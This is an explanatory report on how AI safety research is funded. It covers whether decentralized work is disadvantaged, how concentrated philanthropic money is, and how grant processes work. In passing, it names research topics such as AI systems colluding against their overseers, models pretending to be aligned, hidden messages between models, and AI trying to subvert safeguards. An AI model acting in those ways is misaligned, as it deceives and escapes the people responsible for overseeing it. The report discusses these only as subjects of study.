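# Funding and career incentives in AI safety: are decentralized approaches at a disadvantage?

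## What is decentralized AI safety research, and who says it is disadvantaged?

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its developer or user intends. Other safety researchers measure what a model could help a criminal do, build monitors to catch misbehavior, or work on interpretability, which means trying to work out what computations happen inside a model.

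*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, traces AI safety research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. A few established academics then took it up, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but most of their colleagues considered it a fringe interest until quite recently. Today AI companies do a growing share of the work. Nonprofits do much of the rest, since they have more money than university labs and can move faster. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so the nonprofits rely mostly on private donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. The most prominent donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),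 has given the area more than $205 million since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

Critics of this arrangement say it favors centralized research and leaves decentralized research short of money, jobs and status. They use "decentralized" in at least three senses, and evidence that supports the complaint in one sense is often irrelevant to the others.

### Subject, organization and funding

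Research can be decentralized in its subject, meaning that it deals with many AI systems, developers or human communities with different aims. Single-model alignment, by contrast, studies how to make one system under one developer behave. The main example of decentralized research is multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems, often built by different parties, interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* distinguishes most current groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which are teams under a single person or company, from harder cases that are starting to appear. In these, agents with different owners meet on shared infrastructure and nobody is in charge of the whole.

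The same foundation's report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), lists problems that arise only among groups of AI systems. Two systems might collude when one is supposed to be checking the other. Failures in different systems might be correlated and compound. It might be unclear who is accountable for harm that no single system caused. The report almost entirely omits the possible benefits of multi-agent systems, which include a more decentralized AI industry. So a researcher can study these systems without taking a view on whether AI should be decentralized.

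Research can also be decentralized by organization, when independent researchers and small groups do it rather than large companies and institutes. It can be decentralized by funding too, when many funders decide separately what to pay for. One way to decentralize funding is regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant as they judge best. *Manifund 2025 Regrants*, an announcement from a platform that runs such a program, argues that people who decide alone and answer for the result will back more speculative projects than a committee would.

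In practice, research is often decentralized in one of the three senses but not in another. In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropic donors. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one grant went to a University of Toronto project on sanctioning in groups of language models, which studies how penalties might regulate the behavior of interacting agents. The project's subject is highly decentralized, but its grant comes from a single pool funded in part by four of the largest AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the fund supports independent research, which is fair if "independent" means that the researchers work outside the companies.

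It is just as easy to find the reverse case, in which the organization and funding are decentralized but the research concerns a single model. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that supports many individuals, paid Logan Smith, an independent researcher, a $40,000 stipend for six months of work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can interpret. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* notes that Smith's work closely resembled work that Anthropic published later, and its author believes that Anthropic went on to hire some of the independents whom the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders. One regrantor's page on Manifund also shows $55,000 for several months of independent research on improving sparse autoencoders.

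Single-model work doesn't always need a large institution or much computing power, either. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) asked why GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gives so much attention weight to the first position in any text. Attention weights determine how much each earlier position contributes to the processing of the current one. The researchers, all at Tel Aviv University, used the free 124-million-parameter version and disabled suspected causes one at a time. When they replaced the signal that marks the first position with the signal for the second, the average weight on the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.017.

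Interpretability as a whole is also spread over many employers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agenda for the field and has authors from more than fifteen organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and nonprofits and universities on several continents.

Two of the senses sometimes coincide. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studies language models in public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and free-riders benefit without paying. Its acknowledgments list eight sources of support, including public bodies in Germany, Canada and Switzerland, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

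Reducing one kind of centralization may therefore do nothing about another. For example, a donor who moved money from large institutes to independent researchers might fund more interpretability work, if that is what those researchers want to do.

### Who makes the complaint

The most widely shared complaint is about what safety research studies. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the field has concentrated on threats from individual agents, and that alignment must be a property of whole societies of agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million, similarly says that most safety evaluations analyze models in isolation. DeepMind's position makes it hard to dismiss the complaint as the grievance of people who missed out on grants, and is evidence against the idea that large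 companies have no interest in multi-agent safety.

Transformer's article makes a different complaint, about organization and funding. Its author describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, hire from one another and share friends. As a result, the author argues, "research coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely." The main example is interpretability of the kind that Sharkey and colleagues describe. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. The article, which is based on interviews and cases, gives reasons to expect clustering and cites some people who say they see it, but doesn't count how much work falls in each cluster. Its author wants more scrutiny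 from outside the community, which is different from wanting more research on interacting agents.

### Williams and decentralized collective intelligence

Andy E. Williams makes the most sweeping version of the complaint in a January 2025 forum post, *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall*. Williams argues that current oversight is "linear", meaning that each added auditor can watch another portion of the AI systems in use, while the interactions among those systems grow faster than that. Arithmetic supports this part of the argument. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and if larger groups matter too, the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added agent. If every interaction needed its own check, auditors hired in proportion to the number of agents would fall further behind as that number grew.

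Williams proposes "decentralized collective intelligence" (DCI), in which a large network of people and AI systems would handle oversight and problem-solving. Members would exchange meanings through a common conceptual framework, so that each could build on the others' work. Williams expects the capacity for oversight to grow as fast as what it oversees, because every new member would add links to all the existing ones. This second half of the argument is much weaker than the first. More links do not guarantee more oversight, since links also carry errors and take effort to maintain. The proposal also relies on a process called "semantic backpropagation", which the post does not describe in enough detail for a reader to build or test.

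Williams then gives four reasons why mainstream AI safety has ignored the idea, or "soft-censored" it:

- Major labs want empirical success before they fund a new approach, and DCI could show success only in a large pilot. Williams calls this a Catch-22: no scale without proof, and no proof without scale.
- Prominent safety agendas concentrate on near-term narratives and on shaping policy, and an approach that questions the basic structure of alignment has trouble breaking in.
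- The idea draws on cognitive science, graph theory, knowledge representation and systems thinking, and few labs cover all of these.
- It looks speculative. Small prototypes exist, but big, well-funded frameworks overshadow them and critics call them unproven.

The Catch-22 is the most interesting of the four reasons because it could hold back a good idea even if every funder acted in good faith. But every unproven proposal that needs a large trial faces it, whether the idea is good or bad, and a funder can't pay for all of them. A small, cheap experiment might distinguish DCI if its result made a large one look worthwhile, and the post does suggest small pilots. The fourth reason has a similar problem, since "speculative" may be an accurate description.

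Williams (2025) argues in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* that the order in which two kinds of intelligence arrive decides the long-run outcome. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's, comes before decentralized collective intelligence (DCI), power concentrates and stays concentrated. If DCI comes first, cooperation becomes self-sustaining. Williams therefore wants policymakers to slow AGI down, through treaties and other means, and to redirect funding toward decentralized intelligence research.

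The mathematics in the paper supports less than Williams concludes from it. In one model, newcomers join the AGI network or the DCI network with a probability equal to that network's share of existing connections. Suppose the AGI side has 90 of 100 connections, and each newcomer adds one. Each newcomer then has a 90% chance of joining the AGI side, so that side's expected share stays at 90%. An early lead therefore tends to last, but there is no threshold beyond which the smaller side is bound to disappear, and Williams's argument depends on one. In another model, cooperation spreads whenever it has a higher payoff than defection. With fixed payoffs, it would spread from any starting point, however small, and the order of arrival would not matter.

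The first of those models suggests a plausible account of research funding, though Williams applies it to AI systems. If new researchers and donors join lines of work in proportion to each line's current size, small ones will stay small without anyone having judged them on their merits. Whether this happens is an empirical question. Williams proposes three kinds of evidence for the theory, none of which the paper provides: simulations, historical studies of technological lock-in, and a dataset that tracks how researchers, institutions and computing resources align over time. The dataset would come closest to testing the complaint about funding.

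Both of Williams's texts argue from concepts. They contain no funding totals, no comparison of funding between fields, and no example of a DCI proposal that a funder turned down. At least one grant also counts against the strong version of the claim. The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies back, gave one of its 11 grants to the Institute for Decentralized AI for "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks". That project is separate from Williams's program but closely related to it.

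### What "underfunded" could mean

Calling a line of research underfunded can mean that it gets a small share of resources, that it gets less than its rated merit warrants, or that funders reject its proposals more often than others of equal quality. Each of these claims takes more evidence to establish than the one before.

The share test requires adding up the money, people, or papers and sorting them by topic. Even that can be difficult. In the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund for a breakdown of its grants by cause area and was told that no good one existed yet.

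A small share of funding doesn't by itself prove unfairness. If a funder receives 95 proposals on single-model alignment and 5 on multi-agent safety, all of similar quality, and accepts 40% of each, it will fund 38 of the first and 2 of the second. Multi-agent safety will get 5% of the grants even though the funder treated both areas alike. An area might also have a small share because it is new, its experiments cost less, or its ideas are less promising. And in a field with twenty areas, the average share is 5%, so most areas will look neglected to the people who work on them.

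The merit test compares a line of work's share of funding with a judgment of what the work deserves. That judgment has to be independent of the funder's own decisions, or the comparison is circular. If Transformer is right that the community is close-knit, it will be hard to find knowledgeable raters who don't share the funders' outlook, and specialists in the neglected area stand to gain from rating it highly. The test also needs a rule for turning ratings into money. A rating of importance isn't enough, because a donor cares about what the next dollar would buy, and an important problem with three people ready to work on it can use only so much. A line of work with a large share can still count as underfunded on this test if it deserves a larger one.

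The rejection test comes closest to what people usually mean by bias, but it requires information that funders rarely publish. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from over 100 proposals, and at least two of the 11 concern multi-agent systems. Suppose there were exactly 100 proposals and exactly two multi-agent winners. If 10 of the proposals were on multi-agent topics, their success rate was 20%, against 10% for the rest. If 40 were, it was 5%, against 15% for the rest. The announcement is consistent with either. Overall acceptance rates don't help, because they combine all topics. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave an overall rate of 50.0%, or 37.4% including applications rejected at first screening.

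Acceptance rates by topic would not be enough to show whether funders are biased against multi-agent proposals, because the proposals may differ in quality. A lower rate might mean that the multi-agent proposals were worse, and equal rates could hide a bias if they were better on average. To settle this, reviewers who took no part in the original decision would have to score both the accepted and the rejected proposals. Their scores would still leave out researchers who never applied. The AI Safety Fund's requests for proposals (public calls for applications on topics that the funder lists) covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content, so a researcher who studies interacting agents could reasonably have decided not to apply. Williams's Catch-22 would also often take effect before anyone submits a proposal, so finding no bias in rejections would not rule it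 out.

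## Who pays for AI safety research, and how concentrated is the money?

Philanthropists, AI companies and governments all pay for AI safety research. Many philanthropists publish their grants, which makes it possible to estimate how concentrated their funding is. Estimating this for the whole field is much harder, because AI companies publish very little about what they spend on safety, and published government budgets often don't make clear how much goes to research.

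### How the money grew

Funders made hardly any grants for AI safety in 2014. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and Coefficient Giving began to make grants in the area. Over the following decade the major funds' combined giving rose by about $13 million a year on average. The increase was uneven, partly because Coefficient often paid for several years at once. For example, an $11 million grant in 2021 covered five years of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

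A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022 with money from the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund closed. Many recipients of grants made after August 11 had to return the money. For a few months the field had looked much less dependent on one donor, but all the new money came from one company and ended when that company failed.

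Funding has grown very fast since then. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programs, events and other ways of bringing people in). Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones. A narrower count of Coefficient's AI safety grants gives about $46 million for 2023, so some of the apparent jump to $168 million probably comes from a change in which grants are counted.

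The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Logan Smith's independent work on sparse autoencoders, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a new Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

### The philanthropic funders in 2026

The most useful overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund updates regularly. The table uses the November 1, 2026 version, which replaced some figures from the summer versions. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the shares are calculated from them.

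| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
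| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
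| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Fast multi-donor fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small grants | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German fund backed by the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Regranting and crowdfunding platform | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
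| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | | **566** | | **1,852** | |

In 2026 Coefficient approved a single grant of $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up alignment research. That is more than all the other funders in the table gave in 2025, when their combined total was about $157 million.

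New funders have begun to put money into AI safety, though their contributions are small compared with Coefficient's own growth. Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years in September, and Astralis told job applicants in August that it had already mobilized more than $60 million in 2026. These sums make the July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* look a little too pessimistic. It reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the area for a long time, and that the rising prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

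### How concentrated is it?

Coefficient's share falls from 72% of the 2025 money to 54% of the money expected for 2026. This share doesn't show how the rest is divided. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, includes every funder by summing the squares of their percentage shares. A field with one funder scores 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000.

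Squaring each funder's percentage share and adding the results gives roughly 5,400 for 2025 and roughly 3,300 for 2026. In 2025, Coefficient's 72.2% share contributes about 5,218, Longview's 10.6% contributes 112, and the other six funders contribute about 78 combined. In 2026, Coefficient contributes 2,916, the OpenAI Foundation 182, Longview 117, and the other ten funders about 83 combined.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score. That number rises from 1.9 to 3.0, so philanthropic funding has become meaningfully less concentrated, though it is still very concentrated.

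This change came about even though Coefficient more than doubled its giving, because the other funders together are on course to give more than five times as much as in 2025. The gap between Coefficient and the second-largest funder is set to widen from $349 million to $750 million.

### How much do the errors matter?

The 2026 column is mostly forecasts, and some are weak. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based largely on a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. That program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and the foundation had not published a list of recipients by November 1. If none of this money reached AI safety, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62% and the index would be about 4,200.

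Longview's figure could be wrong in the other direction. In July the bulletin forecast about $350 million by doubling $177 million, the half-year increase in Longview's reported lifetime giving. By November it was instead using a $200 million target, which came from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. With the July number, Coefficient's share would be 50% and the index about 3,000. Announced funding also sometimes fails to arrive. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but according to Manifund this seems not to have happened.

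Double counting is a minor problem. Coefficient made a $25.6 million three-year grant to BlueDot, AISTOF gives some of its money through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons distributes money from donors who appear elsewhere in the table. But removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone entirely from the 2026 column would raise Coefficient's share by only two percentage points.

What counts as AI safety matters a bit more. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 includes its $324 million AI fund and an $85 million fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Counting only the AI fund would put its share at 67%. SFF's figure is also too high, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned only about 86% of that year's recommended money to AI. But Coefficient's public database is missing the Resolution grant and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies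 how to control AI systems that might try to subvert their safeguards.

The 2026 figure includes money for work in 2027 and later, because Coefficient reports commitments and some of its largest grants cover several years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is getting $68 million over three years, and the Redwood grant covers two.

Omitting any one small funder is the limitation that worries me least, because it would barely change the totals, but there are hundreds of small funders. *Announcing Trace*, which introduced Manifund's database, reported more than 700 funders in August 2026.

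 Some of what Trace counts is estimated, and some of it goes to other causes, so its totals can't simply replace the table's.

The money missing from the table could be substantial. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic funding for climate mitigation at $9–15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, when Coefficient reported commitments of $168 million. The comparison can't establish Coefficient's share, because "about 20 times" is loose and the $168 million may leave out its policy grants. But it suggests that Coefficient's share of all philanthropic funding is lower than its 72% share among the funders in the table.

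### Donors and decision-makers

The table counts organizations, which are neither the people who supply the money nor the people who decide where it goes.

Coefficient's share would change if the money were counted by donor. Moskovitz supplies $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and tentatively promised about $5 million to Lightcone's first round. Moving both sums to Coefficient's row would bring its 2026 share to 56%. However, some of Coefficient's money comes from other people. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, provided over $200 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion across all causes. If those donors also provided a fifth of its AI safety money, Good Ventures would have supplied about 58% of the table's 2025 money. This is only a guess, because Coefficient gives no breakdown by cause.

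Who decides on grants matters more to the complaint about centralized funding than who donates. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff on AI safety, out of about 140 at all the funders in the table. This 54% share matches its expected share of the money. The estimate omits part-time evaluators, who do most of the judging at SFF and Lightcone. SFF also lets around 40 people approve faster grants from individual budgets, so one row of the table can cover dozens of separate decisions even if it has only two donors.

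The head of the Transformative AI Fund and one of its advisers are also evaluators for Lightcone, and the founder of AISTOF advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. Two funds that share an evaluator can still reach different decisions, but they are less independent than they appear when listed separately in a table.

In its October 2025 article, Coefficient Giving wrote that it and Good Ventures were "currently a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and that others could correct its blind spots and make new bets. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that AISTOF had been funding some of that research in the meantime. It also said that Good Ventures declines some opportunities that Coefficient considers outstanding, and that many of Coefficient's top grantees want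 only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

This is good evidence that funding is concentrated, since Coefficient knows its own grants and has little reason to exaggerate its dominance. It is weaker evidence about how to fix that, because the article is an appeal to donors who can give at least $250,000 a year and offers them Coefficient's advice on where to give. Donors who follow that advice add money but little independent judgment. However, Coefficient says it mostly advises people on their own giving instead of pooling their money, and it recommends Longview and AISTOF as alternatives.

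Coefficient Giving's more recent grants also show how hard it is to avoid relying on one funder when that funder is growing this quickly. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later, and plans to regrant a small part of its budget to outside researchers.

### Governments

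The largest government program with a clear budget is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does its own safety research. The British science ministry (DSIT, 2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026). Of the philanthropic funders in the table, only Coefficient gave more than that in 2025.

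HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) later announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without specifying how many years it would cover. If spread over four years, the money would raise the planned budget by half.

Most of this money doesn't reach outside researchers. The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff and says it can award more than £15 million in outside grants. It also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million paid for jointly by the government, philanthropists and companies, including AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

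Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a second public source. Its whole budget was £184 million in 2025/26, but it funds many kinds of science, so that number says little about AI safety. Two of its programs are relevant:

- Safeguarded AI, which Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes as backed by £59 million, now uses AI and mathematical proof to make critical systems more secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that the agency cancelled a part of the program that would have given £18 million to one nonprofit.
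- Scaling Trust aims to let AI agents coordinate and negotiate securely on people's behalf. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, it has nearly £50 million.

Both sums are for whole programs, so they shouldn't be added to annual budgets. Scaling Trust still provides a large amount of money for research on interacting agents, from a single public agency.

The US government spends much less on its equivalent institute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal 2026, about a ninth of the British institute's budget. A bill that passed committee in June would authorize $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million,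 then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which received $55 million for AI research and measurement in the same year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). That total includes the center's $10 million, and much of the rest may have little to do with preventing serious harm. DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness in awards of about $1.5 million. The program is a partial exception to Transformer's observation that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment.

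There is no good worldwide total for government spending. Ordinary university research is the hardest to count, because a professor on a public salary may work on safety without a grant that mentions it. Rough estimates of what academia contributed in 2023 ran from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on which research they included. Public programs can also include private money. Coefficient provided $5 million of the $20 million for a National Science Foundation program on safe AI.

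### AI companies

No reliable current total exists for what AI companies spend on their own safety research. An estimate based on headcounts from about 2023 put it at $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. The headcounts were guesses: 5 to 20 safety researchers at DeepMind, 5 to 20 at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic and a handful at Conjecture, a smaller British company. Their typical salaries were then doubled to cover taxes, offices and other costs. The estimate probably undercounted computing costs even then, and the companies have grown a lot since.

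Updating the estimate would require knowing how many safety researchers the companies now employ, what they cost and how much computing power they use. It would also require deciding which work counts, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. If the companies together employed 500 safety researchers at a full cost of $1 million each a year, they would be spending $500 million, more than Coefficient gave in 2025. With 100 researchers at the same cost, they would be spending less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave.

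Companies' contributions to outsiders are easier to find, though much of what they give isn't cash. In October 2026, Nvidia made a five-year commitment of computing power that it valued at $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells training data and expert labor to AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September, part of which pays for experts' time on its own platform. The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with just over $10 million and now appears to be winding down.

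The missing company figures could change how concentrated funding looks across the field. If companies spent as much on safety in 2026 as all the philanthropists in the table combined, Coefficient's share of the total would fall from 54% to 27%. The field might still be just as centralized, because a few companies would control the other half of the money and spend most of it on their own staff.

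## How do grant-makers choose, and how do independent researchers fare?

Safety researchers who don't work for an AI company or an institute usually need a grant, and most of the philanthropic money belongs to funders that don't take general applications. Manifund's November 2026 funder bulletin lists six that do: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself. They expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the bulletin's total. Coefficient Giving accounts for another 54% and takes applications mainly through calls on topics it has chosen. The other 38% comes from funders that mostly find their own grantees or had no open call at the start of November.

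### Program officers

A program officer is a funder's employee who follows an area, looks for promising people and organizations in it, and recommends grants. According to Manifund, Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic usually find grantees through their own research. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but doesn't respond to most of them, and the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies mainly on applications but set up a committee in 2024 to make some grants without them.

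Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) included these criteria in a call for proposals on AI governance: a theory of change (an account of how the work would reduce risk), track record, strategic judgment, the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Newcomers can write a good theory of change, but they have little track record and will find it hard to demonstrate strategic judgment to a grant officer they don't know.

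A grant needs a donor willing to fund it as well as an officer's approval. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed that year, and that its donors had their own preferences and limits. As a result, the distribution of grants across causes reflected less closely than before what its leaders would have recommended without those constraints.

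Unknown researchers and unfamiliar ideas are most likely to be passed over before this process begins, because no officer has heard of them, and nobody records this as a rejection. Waiting times are also hard to define, since the wait is counted only from when an officer gets in touch.

### Requests for proposals

A request for proposals opens funding to researchers the funder doesn't know, provided that their work fits the funder's topics. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, and more if enough good applications arrived. It encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and to reach a decision within roughly two months. Applicants who passed the first step described their research plans,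 organization, timeline and budget. Small grants would usually require only this description and a short video call, while larger grants needed more discussion. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million.

The call listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight that it was especially eager to fund, including tests of whether a model only pretends to be aligned and new ways to make a model break its developer's rules. It marked three others with a dagger, meaning that proposals would face a high bar:

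- language models designed to be more transparent
- conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI
- entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid those three. Andy Williams's decentralized collective intelligence would probably have fallen under "new approaches", so it would have been at a disadvantage before anyone read the details.

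A researcher might want to study how AI agents owned by different companies bargain with one another. None of the 21 areas covers this directly. The two closest starred areas are tests of whether AI systems could collude against their human overseers and research on hidden meanings in the messages that models send each other. The researcher could still apply, since Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the list, but it gave priority to proposals within it. The researcher could instead propose an experiment on collusion and perhaps get funded. That grant would count as support for research on interacting systems, but the bargaining study would not have been done.

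The call's stated motives narrowed the field further. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in AI systems that develop goals in conflict with those of their developers or users, and it warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to this concern. Making that connection would be awkward for researchers who study how a group of agents can cause harm even when each one does what its owner wants.

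Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and said it was not a ranking of the most important research. This bias is defensible, because evaluators make fewer mistakes in areas they know, and a funder that paid for research it couldn't judge would waste money. But the bias can also reinforce itself, because this year's grants produce the results, and often the experts, that evaluators will know best next year.

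A topic list can also steer researchers away from crowded areas. In the same call's section on finding the concepts that a network represents internally, Open Philanthropy asked for methods other than sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. It was trying to reduce the clustering in interpretability that Transformer criticizes.

For most applicants, the short first form decides the outcome. The British-led Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round, according to the AI Security Institute. It invited 101 to submit full applications and funded 60. At least 87% of applications were thus eliminated at the first stage, while about 59% of those that passed it were funded. Familiar ideas have an advantage in a form of a few hundred words, because the applicant needs less space to explain the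 problem.

### The S-process

SFF gives several evaluators, called recommenders, a say in where the money goes without requiring them to agree. To reach them, an application usually needs a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that also guarantees a place in the main round. The donor Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the "Speculators" who can approve these grants. There are about 40 of them, each with roughly $400,000–500,000 to give. Without a Speculation Grant, an application is evaluated only if a recommender personally adds it, which rarely happens. SFF tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). This percentage covers only applications that reached evaluation, so it is not an acceptance rate. SFF gives no figure for how many applications don't get that far.

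In the main round, each recommender estimates how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, depending on how much that applicant has already received. The donor makes similar estimates for the recommenders to indicate how much money to entrust to each. Software then simulates the allocation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

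A simplified example shows why this can help an unusual project. Suppose two recommenders control equal budgets, and one would give a project up to $100,000 while the other would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally and the more enthusiastic recommender pays the remaining $50,000, so the project gets the larger amount. If the first recommender thought the project worthless, the second could still fund it in full, whereas a committee that required a majority would turn it down.

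The 2025 results fit this description. SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a main track of six and two specialized tracks of three each, on freedom and fairness, and all of them could evaluate any eligible application. Of the 88 recommended grants, 30 got all their money from a single track, and others got nearly all of it from one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,561,000 through the freedom track, $46,000 through the main track and nothing through the fairness track. The Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group received $689,000 through the freedom track and $17,000 through the main track.

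Donors decide how much money each recommender controls, and they have trusted some far more than others. SFF expected the freedom track to allocate $2–4 million in 2025, but it allocated $14 million. In 2026 the estimate was again $2–4 million, but the track allocated $31 million, about half of the round. The valuations of three of the round's twelve recommenders therefore determined where that money went. An applicant with an unfamiliar idea needs to convince only one recommender, but it matters a great deal how much money that recommender controls.

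Recommenders are also short of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has taken part in four SFF rounds, wrote that the 2026 recommenders faced over 200 applications after the first filter. SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours, or roughly nine minutes per application, including meetings and notes. Mowshowitz has often spent much longer, sometimes several times as long, and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time". With so little time, a recommender will understand a group they already know much better than an unfamiliar one, even if they don't prefer it.

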